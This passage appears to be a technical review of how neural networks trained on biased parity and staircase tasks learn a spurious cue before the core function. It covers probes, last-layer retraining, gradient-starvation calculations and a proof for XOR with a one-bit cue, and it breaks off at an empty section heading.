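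The evidence for the split is weakened because Qiu and colleagues sorted the neurons by their weights late in training. A neuron counts as a cue neuron if its weights on the cue bits are larger at that point, so cue neurons would be expected to finish with large cue weights. The neurons' earlier history is more informative, because the sorting rule does not require the eventual core neurons to lack an early spike. A stricter test would label the neurons as soon as the network has learned the cue, predict which of them will later carry the core parity, and count the errors. Qiu and colleagues instead show a few selected neurons and a random batch of each kind.

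Nobody has proved that the split must happen. Qiu and colleagues assume it in some of their calculations, and expect that proving the two groups stay separate would be especially hard. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw a similar split in their simulations of the two-bit parity, but did not prove it either.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the split in a four-layer network, which they trained on a staircase function of 14 bits with a 10-bit staircase as the cue. Only the first hidden layer receives the input bits directly, so they labeled the first-layer neurons by their weights on the bits, then labeled the neurons in each later layer by their weights on the neurons already labeled in the layer below. Core and cue neurons each took input mainly from neurons of their own type. This suggests that the split is not limited to networks with one hidden layer, but they tested a staircase, not a parity.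 Any mislabeled neuron in the first layer would also distort the labels in later layers.

### Reading the hidden layer with a probe

A neuron's weights show which bits it responds to, but they do not directly show whether the neurons can jointly produce a parity, which also depends on their biases. Decoded correlation tests this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input. Here the probe is a logistic regression that predicts the core parity, or the cue, from the outputs of the 100 hidden neurons.

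Fitting and scoring the probe on balanced examples is essential because, on the training distribution, it could reach 90% accuracy on the core parity by relying only on the cue neurons. On balanced data those neurons don't help, so a high score means that the hidden layer represents the parity itself. With 2,000 test examples, chance can produce a correlation of about 0.04 in either direction, so very small scores may be noise. Qiu and colleagues used the default settings in scikit-learn, a standard software library, and found that adjusting the regularization barely improved the scores.

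A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes such a case in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the activity at image patches containing objects, but that activity had no causal influence on the model's answer. In the middle layers, activity that the probe could barely decode did influence the answer.

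The way a researcher fits a probe also affects whether it measures activity that the model uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this with the language model Llama-2-7B in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They fitted probes for people's years of birth, then replaced the part of the model's activity that each probe measured with the corresponding part for another person. If the model used that part, its predicted decade of birth should have moved towards the other person's. The replacement brought the prediction no closer than leaving the model alone when the probe was fitted by ordinary least squares, but it roughly halved the mean squared error when the probe penalized large weights. Scikit-learn's logistic regression penalizes large weights by default, which makes a failure as severe as the least-squares probe's less likely in the parity experiments but does not rule it out.

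The parity task would allow a simple direct test of whether the network still uses the cue, because flipping one cue bit reverses the cue and leaves the core parity unchanged. Any consistent change in the logit after the flip would show that it does. Without that test, the best evidence comes from the weights in the last layer.

### Strong cues remain in the hidden layer

Whether the network retains the cue depends on how often the cue agrees with the label. Qiu and colleagues found that at an agreement rate of about 0.6, both the decoded cue correlation and the total weight on the cue neurons fell as the network learned the core parity. At high agreement rates, both stayed high even after extended training. The weights remained large in both the hidden layer and the last layer, and adding regularization to the loss did not remove them.

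In both cases, the cue stopped getting stronger around the time core correlation overtook cue correlation. Only the weak cue then faded, which Qiu and colleagues describe as an unusual kind of forgetting. Networks are better known for losing an earlier skill when training moves to different data, but here the data distribution never changed.

With a strong cue, the network can therefore classify every string correctly and still have working cue neurons. Judging by their last-layer weights, these neurons probably still affect the network's confidence. A calculation by Qiu and colleagues gives a reason, which is that a usually correct cue can keep lowering the loss while the network's confidence in the core parity is limited. Retention also depends on the training method. On staircase functions, *The Rich and the Simple* reports a lower decoded cue correlation with Adam than with SGD.

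At an agreement rate of 0.9, the network learns the core parity while the cue neurons are still in place, so it does not have to remove them first. The core signal only has to become strong enough to outweigh them. This casts some doubt on the explanation that Qiu and colleagues suggested, that learning times rise steeply at high agreement rates partly because a strong cue is hard to unlearn. If the cue neurons slow the other neurons' learning, they probably do so through the output that all the neurons share.

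### Refitting the last layer

When the hidden layer represents both features, retraining only the last layer can change which feature the predictions depend on. This is an established way to make image and text classifiers rely less on spurious cues. Qiu and colleagues applied it to the Boolean tasks, refitting the layer once on biased data, with the same agreement rate as in training, and once on balanced data. They compared the average last-layer weight on core neurons with the average on cue neurons.

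| Task | Last layer | Average weight, core neurons | Average weight, cue neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | original | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.58 |
| Parity | refitted on biased data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.56 |
| Parity | refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |
| Staircase | original | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.79 |
| Staircase | refitted on biased data | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Staircase | refitted on balanced data | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |

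All the weights shrink, so the ratios are more informative than the sizes. On the parity task, refitting on balanced data cut the average weight on core neurons by 63% and on cue neurons by 99%. The two largest ratios are imprecise because each divides by a weight that rounds to 0.01. The unrounded weight could be between 0.005 and 0.015, so the parity ratio could be between about 38 and 115 and the staircase ratio between 11 and 35. Throughout these ranges, balanced refitting almost disconnects the cue neurons from the output.

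The results for biased data are less clear. The ratio more than doubled for parities but rose only from 1.79 to 2.13 for staircases, where the weights on both kinds of neuron fell by about 90%. Qiu and colleagues report that refitting on the training data with a heavy L1 penalty, which adds the total size of the weights to the loss, made networks markedly more robust. Such a penalty could explain the improvement on the parity task, because if the core neurons already predict every label, the cue neurons are largely redundant and keeping weight on them adds to the loss.

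Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give reason to doubt that biased refitting helps in general. They varied the minority groups in four standard image and text datasets from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups. An agreement rate of 0.9 corresponds to about 11% on this scale. Refitting generally improved accuracy on the worst-performing group only when the new data were better balanced than the original training data. Hill and colleagues used no explicit regularization, so their results do not contradict those of Qiu and colleagues. But they suggest that the gain on biased parity data may depend on the regularization penalty, and that a better weight ratio does not by itself guarantee better predictions.

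Qiu and colleagues found that last-layer retraining raised core correlation most in the early stages of training. For example, suppose the cue neurons move the logit by 2 and the core neurons move it by 1. On minority examples they push in opposite directions, so the network gets all of these examples wrong and its core correlation is zero. Without the cue neurons, the core signal gives the right sign on every example, and core correlation rises to 1. Later in training, the core neurons might move the logit by 5. The network then classifies the minority examples correctly despite the cue, so refitting reduces the cue's influence without changing any predictions. Refitting would also not help at the very start, before the hidden layer contains a usable core signal. The gain is therefore largest in between, when a probe can decode the core parity but the original last layer still gives the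 cue more weight.

Refitting the last layer cannot supply a feature that the hidden layer has failed to learn. Qiu and colleagues saw this limit on a harder staircase task, with a 14-bit core, a 10-bit cue, an agreement rate of 0.9 and 60,000 fixed examples. The network reached a core correlation of 0.56, and refitting on balanced data raised it to 0.62. A network trained from scratch on balanced data reached 0.76. Refitting closed less than a third of the gap, which suggests that the cue had mostly impaired the hidden layer's learning of the core function.

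## Gradient calculations that explain the delay

Core neurons and cue neurons respond to different bits, but the network adds their outputs into a single logit. The logit determines how much each example contributes to the gradient, so once some neurons have learned the cue, each example's contribution changes for all the others. Qiu and colleagues calculate how this affects learning of the core bits at the start of training, just after the network has learned the cue, and while it grows confident in the core parity. Each calculation assumes that the earlier phases left the network in a particular state, so together they do not follow one network through the whole of training.

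### The cue's head start

Qiu and colleagues analyze the start of training using the idealized network from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Every starting weight is +1 or -1, and every bias is smaller than 1. The neurons come in pairs with opposite output weights, so the network initially outputs zero on every string. The core parity and the cue each have an even number of bits, and the full input string has an odd number.

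Consider a neuron whose input weights and output weight all start at +1. As in the ordinary parity problem, the push on its weight for bit j is the average of y·xⱼ, with inactive examples counted as zero. (This uses twice the logistic loss, as Qiu and colleagues do. The doubling has no effect on the ratios below.) On the biased data, each string x has probability 2⁻ⁿ · [1 + (2λ-1) · f_c(x) · f_s(x)]. The label is f_c(x), and f_c(x) times itself is 1, so the push splits into two averages over uniformly random strings:

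push on bit j = (average of f_c·xⱼ) + (2λ-1) · (average of f_s·xⱼ)

The first average is the push in an ordinary parity problem, where the core parity is the label. The second is the push when the cue is the label, and its contribution is proportional to the cue's correlation with the true label. Each average equals half a Fourier coefficient of the majority function. The table below gives the pushes in terms of ξ(k), the coefficient of degree k. Its last column gives their values for a ten-bit core, a four-bit cue, 21 input bits and λ = 0.9.

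| Type of bit | Push | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | ½ξ(c+1) + (λ-½)ξ(s-1) | -0.0038 |
| Core | ½ξ(c-1) + (λ-½)ξ(s+1) | 0.0008 |
| Irrelevant | ½ξ(c+1) + (λ-½)ξ(s+1) | 0.0005 |

The example has 21 bits instead of the 20 in the experiments because a majority vote among an even number of bits can tie. It uses the coefficients ξ(3) = -0.00927, ξ(5) = 0.00164, ξ(9) = 0.000294 and ξ(11) = -0.000240.

What matters for learning is how far the push on a bit differs from the push on an irrelevant bit. Subtracting the last row from the others gives

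cue advantage = (λ-½) · |ξ(s-1) - ξ(s+1)|

core advantage = ½ · |ξ(c-1) - ξ(c+1)|

In the example, the cue advantage is 0.4 × 0.0109 = 0.0044 and the core advantage is 0.5 × 0.00053 = 0.00027, about 16 times smaller. The cue weights decrease in this neuron and increase in its partner, which has the opposite output weight, but in both they quickly separate from the other weights.

The ratio of 16 may understate the cue's lead. The coefficients for core and irrelevant bits, 0.000294 and -0.000240, differ mainly in sign. The Fourier gap compares only the sizes of coefficients, and by that measure the cue's gap is more than a hundred times the core's.

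Noise in the gradient makes the difference in advantages more important. An estimate of the difference between two weights' pushes from a single example has an error with a standard deviation of about 1. Averaging over about 50,000 examples reduces this error to the size of the cue advantage, but reducing it to the size of the core advantage takes about 14 million. These figures assume that the weights stay at their starting values. During training the weights move, and in the experiments of *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* the Fourier gap tended to widen as they did.

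The core advantage does not depend on λ. At the first step, the cue adds the same amount to the pushes on core and irrelevant bits, so it does not make the core bits harder to distinguish. The initial gradient therefore explains why the network learns the cue first, but not why it learns the core parity later than it would without a cue.

Qiu and colleagues use the cue's advantage to prove that a network can learn the cue under a simplified procedure called layer-wise training. The procedure takes one large gradient step on the hidden layer, sets the weights with small gradients to zero, then freezes that layer and trains only the last one. If the core has many more bits than the cue, the number of examples required grows as n to a power proportional to s.

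The bound also divides by λ, so it cannot describe the behavior near λ = 0.5. It stays finite at λ = 0.5, even though the cue then carries no information about the label. The cue advantage is proportional to λ − ½, so the number of examples needed should grow like 1/(λ − ½)² as λ approaches 0.5.

The proof also requires on the order of 2ˢ neurons, because a neuron with random starting signs has a suitable pattern on the s cue bits with probability 2⁻ˢ. For a ten-bit core parity, the same argument would require more than a thousand neurons, but the trained networks learned such a parity with a hundred.

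### The best prediction from the cue alone

The next calculation starts once the network has learned the cue and nothing else. Suppose its logit is g·f_s(x), so that g measures its confidence in the cue. The cue is right on a fraction λ of examples, and the average logistic loss is

λ · log(1 + e^(-g)) + (1-λ) · log(1 + e^g)

The derivative with respect to g is p - λ, where p = 1/(1 + e^(-g)) is the probability that the network assigns to the cue's answer. The loss is therefore lowest when p = λ, which means

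g = log(λ/(1-λ))

At λ = 0.9 the best logit is log 9, or about 2.2. The network gives the cue's answer a probability of 90%, which is how often the cue is right. This lowers the average loss from 0.69 to about 0.33. More confidence would raise the average loss, because the increase on the minority examples would outweigh the decrease on the rest.

### How the cue weakens the core gradient

With the ordinary logistic loss, every example has weight 0.5 in the gradient when the logit is zero. At the best cue-only logit, examples where the cue is right have weight 1-λ, and minority examples have weight λ. For λ = 0.9, the totals are as follows.

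| Examples | Share of the data | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with the label | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Cue disagrees with the label | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The minority examples are nine times rarer but count nine times as much, so the two groups have equal total weight. This happens for every λ, because each total is λ(1-λ). Such an equal blend is the uniform distribution. For any neuron outside the cue subnetwork, the weighted data therefore give the same gradient as an ordinary parity problem, only smaller. The total weight is 2λ(1-λ) instead of ½, so the cue multiplies the core gradient by

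2λ(1-λ) / ½ = 4λ(1-λ)

Qiu and colleagues write that the gradient is "4λ(1-λ) smaller", but their proof shows that it is 4λ(1-λ) times as large. At λ = 0.6, the factor is 0.96, so the gradient is 4% smaller, not 96% smaller.

| Agreement rate λ | Best cue-only logit | Core gradient, relative to no cue | Inverse of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
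| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.04 | 25 |

The derivation assumes that the remaining neurons' combined output is still close to zero but places no condition on their individual weights. The core bits keep the same advantage relative to the irrelevant bits, and only the learning speed changes. With plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as training the remaining neurons at a lower learning rate. An optimizer that rescales gradients, such as Adam, might offset part of the reduction.

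The cue also makes the gradient noisier relative to its size. Qiu and colleagues calculate only the average gradient, but the effect on noise follows from the same assumptions. The variance of the gradient depends on the average squared weight of the examples. Without a cue this is ¼. With the cue learned, it is

λ(1-λ)² + (1-λ)λ² = λ(1-λ)

The variance thus falls by the same factor as the gradient, 4λ(1-λ). The number of examples needed to detect a signal is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the signal, so it grows by a factor of 1/(4λ(1-λ)). At λ = 0.99, measuring the core gradient equally well takes about 25 times as many examples. It would take 50 times as many if only the minority examples were useful, but the agreeing examples supply half of the remaining signal.

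The general mechanism was known before the parity experiments. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where a feature present in most examples of a class slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates it with a network of 500 hidden neurons that separates two classes of points in a plane. In one arrangement, the network uses both the horizontal and vertical positions. When the points are shifted slightly, the horizontal position is enough to bring the loss close to zero, and the network ignores the vertical one.

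In that example, the easy feature classifies every training point correctly, so the gradient can almost vanish. A parity cue with λ below 1 misclassifies the minority examples, so some gradient remains. The factor 4λ(1-λ) gives its size and reaches zero only when the cue is perfect.

LaBonte and Muthukumar find the same cue-only optimum and the same total weight, 2λ(1-λ), in an idealized model of a single neuron that responds to both features. They define λ the opposite way, but this does not matter here because swapping λ and 1-λ leaves the product unchanged.

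### As confidence in the core parity grows

Once the core neurons affect the output, the cue-only optimum no longer applies. For this phase, Qiu and colleagues assume that the network's logit is

h(x) = γ_s·f_s(x) + γ_c·f_c(x)

Here γ_s is the contribution of the cue neurons and γ_c that of the core neurons, and each has the same size on every string. The logit in favor of the correct label is γ_c + γ_s when the cue is right and γ_c - γ_s when it is wrong. For a given γ_c, the best γ_s gives the agreeing examples and the minority examples equal total weight in the gradient:

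λ / (1 + e^(γ_c+γ_s)) = (1-λ) / (1 + e^(γ_c-γ_s))

Solving this equation for λ = 0.9 gives the values below. The last column compares the core gradient with that of a network with the same core contribution but no cue.

| Core contribution γ_c | Best cue contribution γ_s | Core gradient, relative to no cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
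| 5 | 1.11 | 0.60 |

The slowdown eases but does not disappear as the network becomes more confident in the core parity. For very large γ_c, the factor in the last column approaches 2√(λ(1-λ)), which is 0.6 at λ = 0.9 and about 0.2 at λ = 0.99. Even late in training, the core gradient at λ = 0.99 is only about a fifth as strong as it would be without a cue.

A strong cue also raises the level the core signal must reach before it changes any predictions. The network classifies minority examples correctly only when γ_c exceeds γ_s. If γ_s stays at its best value throughout, this happens at a core contribution of about 1.0 for λ = 0.8, 1.4 for λ = 0.9 and 2.6 for λ = 0.99. In this model, core correlation stays at zero until the core contribution reaches that level, then jumps to 1.

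### Why the cue stays in the network

The best cue contribution is positive whenever λ is above 0.5 and γ_c is finite. To see why, suppose a network has learned the core parity and its cue contribution is zero. All examples then have the same weight in the gradient, and at λ = 0.9 those that agree with the cue outnumber the others nine to one. A small positive cue contribution makes the network more confident on the larger group and less confident on the smaller one, which lowers the average loss.

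In the loss formula of Qiu and colleagues, the best γ_s approaches ½·log(λ/(1-λ)) as γ_c grows without limit, although they write that it tends to zero. This limit is half the value of γ_s at the cue-only optimum, so γ_s falls from 2.2 to 1.1 when λ = 0.9. The correction strengthens their case that the cue persists, since even a network with nearly perfect confidence in the core parity can lower its loss by using the cue.

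If the cue contribution γ_s is above its best value, the gradient may also take a long time to reduce it. Suppose γ_s is still 2.2 when γ_c reaches 5. The best value of γ_s is then 1.11, but the gradient pulling it down is about 80 times weaker than the one that first raised it from zero, because the network already classifies nearly all examples confidently.

On balanced data, where λ = 0.5, the best cue contribution is zero at every level of core confidence. This explains why refitting the last layer on balanced examples almost disconnected the cue neurons. The table is also consistent with the finding that refitting helps most early in training, when γ_c is small and the cue contribution is largest.

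The calculation explains less well why a weak cue fades. At λ = 0.6 the best cue contribution falls from 0.41 to 0.20, the same proportion as at λ = 0.9. Yet in the experiments the hidden layer lost much of its information about the cue at 0.6 and kept it at high agreement rates. A weak cue may be easier to lose because its contribution is small, but the formula does not imply that the network must forget it.

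The cue neurons do not switch to the core parity because, if the cue bits alone determine whether a neuron is active, its core weights receive no gradient. The gradient on the weight for core bit j is then an average of terms, each of which is xⱼ times a quantity that depends only on the cue bits and the core parity. Once these are fixed, xⱼ is still equally likely to be +1 or -1, because the other core bits can produce either parity, so the terms cancel.

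Qiu and colleagues' condition for this is that the neuron's core weights add up to less in size than each of its cue weights. The condition is not quite enough, because if the four cue weights are equal, their contributions cancel on 6 of the 16 settings of the cue bits, and even small core weights can then decide whether the neuron is active. A suitable bias avoids the problem. If the four weights are 1 and the bias is an odd number, the cue bits and the bias always add up to at least 1 in size, so core weights that total less than 1 cannot change the result. The irrelevant weights must also be too small to change it.

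### Comparison with the measured learning times

Learning time rises steeply once the agreement rate reaches about 0.8. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the cue's initial gradient exceeds the core's only when the agreement rate is high enough. Their formulas give the agreement rate above which this happens. The following table uses a ten-bit core and 21 input bits.

| Cue degree | Cue advantage at λ = 0.9 | Ratio to core advantage | λ at which the two are equal |
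|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.074 | 278 | 0.501 |
| 4 | 0.0044 | 16 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.00087 | 3.3 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 1.3 | 0.82 |

With a four-bit cue, the cue's gradient overtakes the core's at an agreement rate of about 0.52. If this crossing caused the steep rise in learning time, the rise would begin just above 0.5. With an eight-bit cue, the crossing is at 0.82, close to the observed rise, but a threshold set by the crossing would move with the number of bits in the cue. Measuring how long the same core parity takes to learn with two-bit and eight-bit cues, at many agreement rates, would directly test whether the rise moves this way.

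The factor 4λ(1-λ) fits the shape of the results better. Scaling learning time by its inverse adds 4% at λ = 0.6 and 56% at 0.8, then multiplies the time by 2.8 at 0.9 and by 25 at 0.99. The curve rises smoothly, with no threshold, but most of the rise comes above 0.8. The late-stage factor, 2√(λ(1-λ)), also fits the slower improvement of networks with λ above 0.9 after the sudden rise in core correlation. Without exact epoch counts, this comparison supports the shape of the curve but can't confirm the predicted sizes of the delays.

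The same factor explains part of the effect of the cue's degree. Let T₀ be the time the network needs to learn the core parity without a cue, and T_s the time it takes to learn the cue. If the core gradient is unaffected before T_s and drops by a factor r = 4λ(1-λ) afterwards, the total time is roughly

T = T_s + (T₀ - T_s)/r

The degree of the cue affects the total time only through T_s. At λ = 0.9, a cue that the network learns almost at once makes the total time 2.8 times as long. The factor falls to 2.3 if learning the cue takes a quarter of T₀, and to 1.9 if it takes half. A simpler cue causes a longer delay because the core gradient spends more of the training at its reduced size, which agrees with the direction of the measured effect.

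The formula also predicts that very easy cues all cause nearly the same delay. The total time is 2.76 T₀ for a cue that takes 1% of T₀ to learn and 2.69 T₀ for one that takes 5%. A large difference between one-bit and two-bit cues would therefore need another explanation.

Cues almost as complex as the core parity are harder to reconcile with the calculation. If the network takes nearly as long to learn the cue as to learn the core, T_s is close to T₀ and the formula predicts almost no delay. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless found a substantial one. Part of the answer may be that the core gradient weakens before the network has finished learning the cue. If the network assigns probability p to the cue's answer, the factor is

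2 · [λ(1-p) + (1-λ)p]

At λ = 0.9, it falls steadily from 1 at p = 0.5 to 0.68 at p = 0.7 and 0.36 at p = 0.9. Competition between the features for the same neurons could add to the delay, but the calculations do not include it.

### Assumptions that nobody has proved

The more general factor also shows how much the predicted delay depends on the assumption that the network fits the cue exactly. At λ = 0.9, the factor is 0.36 for an exact fit and 0.28 for an overconfident network that assigns the cue's answer a probability of 95%. If the network is completely confident in the cue, only the minority examples contribute, and the factor is 2(1-λ), or 0.2. The predicted slowdown at this stage therefore ranges from 2.8 times for an exact fit to 5 times for complete confidence. A moderate error in the fit would change the size of the delay but would not remove it.

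The assumption of separate subnetworks is more important. The factor 4λ(1-λ) holds exactly only if the combined output of the neurons that have learned the cue depends on the cue alone. If their output also varied with individual core bits, examples with the same cue and label could have different weights, and the weighted data would no longer match an ordinary parity problem. The recorded weights show that most neurons specialize, but they do not establish that the cue neurons' combined output depends only on the cue at the point in training when the calculation requires it.

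The later calculation similarly assumes that the core neurons' contribution has the same size on every string. This might not hold for a network that has only partly learned the parity, since it may be confident on some strings and uncertain on others. Qiu and colleagues assume it because uneven confidence would slow learning by different amounts on different examples, and a single ratio could not describe the result.

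The stages also do not form one continuous training run. Layer-wise training freezes the hidden layer after its first step, so the procedure that provably learns the cue cannot then build core neurons. The slowdown calculation, however, requires the hidden weights to keep changing. A proof connecting the stages would have to follow both layers as they train together and show that the network reaches the cue-only optimum with enough neurons left to learn the core parity. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the earlier analysis lacks such an end-to-end treatment, and they provide one for a two-bit parity with a very strong one-bit cue.

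## A complete proof for a two-bit parity with a one-bit cue

LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze ordinary online SGD on both layers of a ReLU network to connect the stages of training for a two-bit parity (XOR) with a one-bit cue. Their analysis runs from the random starting weights until the network follows the cue on almost every example. The label is -x1x2, the cue is x3, and the other n-3 bits are irrelevant. The formulas below use λ for the agreement rate, whereas their paper uses it for the minority fraction.

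### XOR without a cue

The proof builds on an earlier one for the same network and label with no cue. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proves that SGD learns XOR from about n·polylog(n) examples, where n is the number of input bits and polylog(n) is a fixed power of log n. Kernel methods, which include networks whose hidden weights barely move during training, need on the order of n² examples. Earlier proofs that came close to n examples changed the network or the training procedure, gave the learner information about the coordinates, or relied on computations too slow to carry out.

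The neurons in this network have no biases, and four of them are enough to compute the label:

-x1x2 = ½(|x1-x2| - |x1+x2|)

Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, one for each sign. A neuron with a positive output weight therefore helps if its hidden weights point along x1-x2, or the opposite way, and a neuron with a negative output weight helps if they point along x1+x2, or the opposite way. This useful direction is the neuron's XOR direction.

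Every neuron starts with a random weight vector of length θ and an output weight of θ or -θ. Only about 1/√n of the vector's length lies in the XOR direction, and the gradient on that part is roughly proportional to its current size. This is because neither x1 nor x2 alone is correlated with the label, so they produce a useful gradient only on examples where they determine whether the neuron is active. Such examples are rare when the neuron's weights on x1 and x2 are small.

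The XOR direction thus grows exponentially from a very small start. Growing by a factor of √n takes on the order of log(n)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. Increasing the input from 100 bits to 10,000 only doubles this number.

Glasgow divides training into two phases. In the first, the network's output is close to zero and the neurons develop almost independently. The second begins once enough neurons have found the XOR direction. SGD then enlarges their weights and balances them across the four combinations of x1 and x2. Training both layers together is important because a neuron that has found the XOR direction gains a larger output weight, which increases the gradient on its hidden weights, which in turn increases its output weight. If the output weights stayed fixed, the useful neurons would grow only linearly, and the proof could not rule out that the others would grow just as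 fast.

### How the cue takes over

A one-bit cue does not have to grow from a small start in this way, because x3 correlates with the label by itself. Near the beginning of training, the push on a neuron's cue weight is approximately

a · (λ-½)

where a is the neuron's output weight. The push does not depend on how large the cue weight already is. It has the same sign as a, because a neuron that raises the logit lowers the loss if it is active mostly when x3 is +1.

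About half of the neurons start with a cue weight whose sign is opposite to that of their output weight. These cue weights are only about θ/√n in size, so the push soon reverses their signs. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that every neuron's cue weight has the same sign as its output weight after about √(log n)/(η√n) steps. With 10,000 input bits, and ignoring constant factors, this is about 1/300 of the log(n)/η steps needed to learn XOR.

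Once the signs match, the cue weight and the output weight reinforce each other, and both grow exponentially. The XOR direction is growing as well. Up to constant factors, the two change as follows at each step:

| Part of the neuron | Growth per step |
|---|---|
| Cue weight | η · (current size + θ) |
| XOR direction | at most η · (current size + θ·polylog(n)/√n) |

The cue weight and the component along the XOR direction both grow in proportion to their current size, and they differ mainly in the added term. With 10,000 bits, this term is about a hundred times larger for the cue, ignoring powers of log n. The cue weight therefore gets an early lead, and the XOR component cannot catch up. After about log log(n)/η more steps, the cue weight dominates the other weights in every neuron, and the sign of the network's output matches x3 on nearly all examples.

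The cue has not yet slowed learning along the XOR direction. This agrees with the gradient calculation for higher-degree parities, where a cue initially does not change the core bits' advantage over the irrelevant bits.

LaBonte and Muthukumar point out a practical use for knowing the length of this period. Just Train Twice, a method for reducing reliance on cues, stops a first training run early and gives extra weight to the examples that the network misclassified. The method depends on most of those examples being minority examples. If the first run stops before the network relies mainly on the cue, its mistakes may be largely unrelated to the cue.

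Much of the proof deals with the irrelevant bits. Each neuron has n-3 weights on them, which could together outweigh the cue even if each one is tiny. To control these weights, LaBonte and Muthukumar compare sums of random bits with a normal distribution. They can also treat the network's output as zero for only about log log(n)/η steps, compared with about log(n)/η in Glasgow's proof, because the cue increases the output so quickly.

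### How confidence suppresses the XOR direction

For most of the remaining training, the network's logit is close to g·x3, where g is an average of the squared cue weights. The logit in favor of the correct label is therefore about g on majority examples and -g on minority examples. Each cue weight changes by approximately

η · (cue weight) · (λ - p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(-g))

As before, p is the probability that the network assigns to the cue's answer. The cue weights grow while p is below λ, so g, the average of their squares, approaches log(λ/(1-λ)), the same cue-only optimum that Qiu and colleagues found. They assumed that the network reaches this optimum, whereas here the formula comes from following how the weights change. Growth slows as p rises. If λ is close to 1, the factor λ-p falls from about 0.5 at g = 0 to about 0.05 at g = 3.

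Growth in the XOR direction slows much more. LaBonte and Muthukumar bound it by terms that shrink exponentially as the cue weight increases. One reason is that the network already classifies the majority examples correctly and confidently, so those examples contribute little to the gradient, and this setting has very few minority examples to compensate. The other is that the large cue weight almost entirely determines which neurons are active, so x1 and x2 rarely change this. Over the whole phase, the XOR direction grows by at most a fixed power of log n, far less than the factor of about √n it needs.

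### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem applies when the minority fraction, 1-λ, is far below 1/log n. Under this condition, after T steps, with probability at least 1-n^(-C) for a large constant C, the network's accuracy is at least 1-n^(-C) on majority examples and at most n^(-C) on minority examples. For large n, its core correlation is therefore near 0 and its cue correlation is near 1.

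The condition on the minority fraction keeps the cue weight growing until the end of the analysis, when g is about log log n and 1-p is about e^(-g), or 1/log n. The cue weight grows only while λ is above p, so the minority fraction must be below 1/log n.

With natural logarithms, 1/log n is about 0.22 for 100 bits, 0.14 for 1,000 and 0.07 for a million. "Far below" means that the ratio of the minority fraction to 1/log n tends to zero as n grows, so these numbers are not cutoffs. Any fixed agreement rate, even 0.99, violates the condition once n is large enough. The earlier phases do not need this condition, so the proof that the cue takes over first also covers fixed agreement rates.

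The other requirements are also severe. The width must be well above log⁵(n), the learning rate well below 1/log³(n), and the batch size well above n·log⁶(n)/θ². With n = 100, θ = 0.01, and every constant set to 1, the network would need more than 2,000 neurons and more than nine billion examples per batch. LaBonte and Muthukumar see the same phases in a simulation with ten neurons and batches of 5,000, so these requirements probably reflect the method of proof more than the behavior of the network.

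The time T depends on the size of the starting weights:

| Starting scale θ | Steps T, up to a constant factor | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 divided by a power of log n | log(n)/(η·log log n) | n·polylog(n) |
| 1 divided by a power of n | log(n)/η | a higher power of n |

LaBonte and Muthukumar conclude that the cue dominates even when the network has seen enough examples to learn XOR alone. In the first row, this holds only up to the log log factor, which makes T slightly shorter than the time in which the XOR direction could grow by √n. A network without the cue would therefore not have learned XOR by step T either. In the second row, the number of steps matches Glasgow's, but the starting weights are much smaller, which LaBonte and Muthukumar acknowledge probably slows XOR learning too. So the theorem does not give a case where two networks differ only in the cue and just one has learned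 XOR by step T.

The result does prove the suppression that matters for the mechanism. Without a cue, the XOR direction would grow by a constant factor about every 1/η steps. Over the time in the first row, its total growth would exceed any fixed power of log n, whereas with the cue it is at most a fixed power of log n. The cue therefore slows the search for XOR well before the search would have ended.

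The theorem covers training only up to step T, so it does not establish how long the suppression lasts or whether the network eventually learns XOR.

### Simulations with more minority examples

If the agreement rate stays fixed as n grows, the last part of the proof no longer applies, and LaBonte and Muthukumar use simulations instead. In the 100-bit runs where some neurons learned XOR from about step 500, the cue weights first rose exponentially and then fell. By the end, neurons with large weights in the XOR direction had small cue weights, and vice versa. More neurons learned XOR when minority examples were more common, but some kept the cue in every case.

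In a second set of runs with 50 neurons, LaBonte and Muthukumar tracked the average logit in favor of the correct label for each group. At high agreement rates, this logit stayed strongly negative on minority examples. At lower rates it recovered, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. They also repeated the simulations with 1,000 input bits and 100 neurons, and with smaller starting weights. They present single training runs without error bars, so the charts do not show how much the results vary between runs.

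They suggest that the cue weights overshoot the cue-only optimum and then shrink, which lets the network learn XOR. Their own formula makes this unlikely. The factor λ-p shrinks to zero as the network approaches the optimum, so with small steps the cue weight should level off without overshooting. In the gradient calculations of Qiu and colleagues, the best cue contribution falls as the core contribution rises. The drop in the cue weights is therefore more likely a result of learning XOR than its cause.

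These simulations also differ from the experiments with a ten-bit parity and a four-bit cue, where the neurons that ended up with the core parity never had a spike in their cue weights. With a one-bit cue, the push a·(λ-½) acts on every neuron, and the proof shows that the cue comes to dominate all of them, even at a fixed agreement rate. Any neuron that later learns XOR must therefore have responded mainly to the cue for a time. With a four-bit cue, the gradient on each cue weight depends on the neuron's starting weights on the other cue bits, so not every neuron is pushed toward the cue and some can avoid learning it altogether. The final split looks similar in both cases, but the neurons may reach it in different ways.

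### A formula for the crossing time

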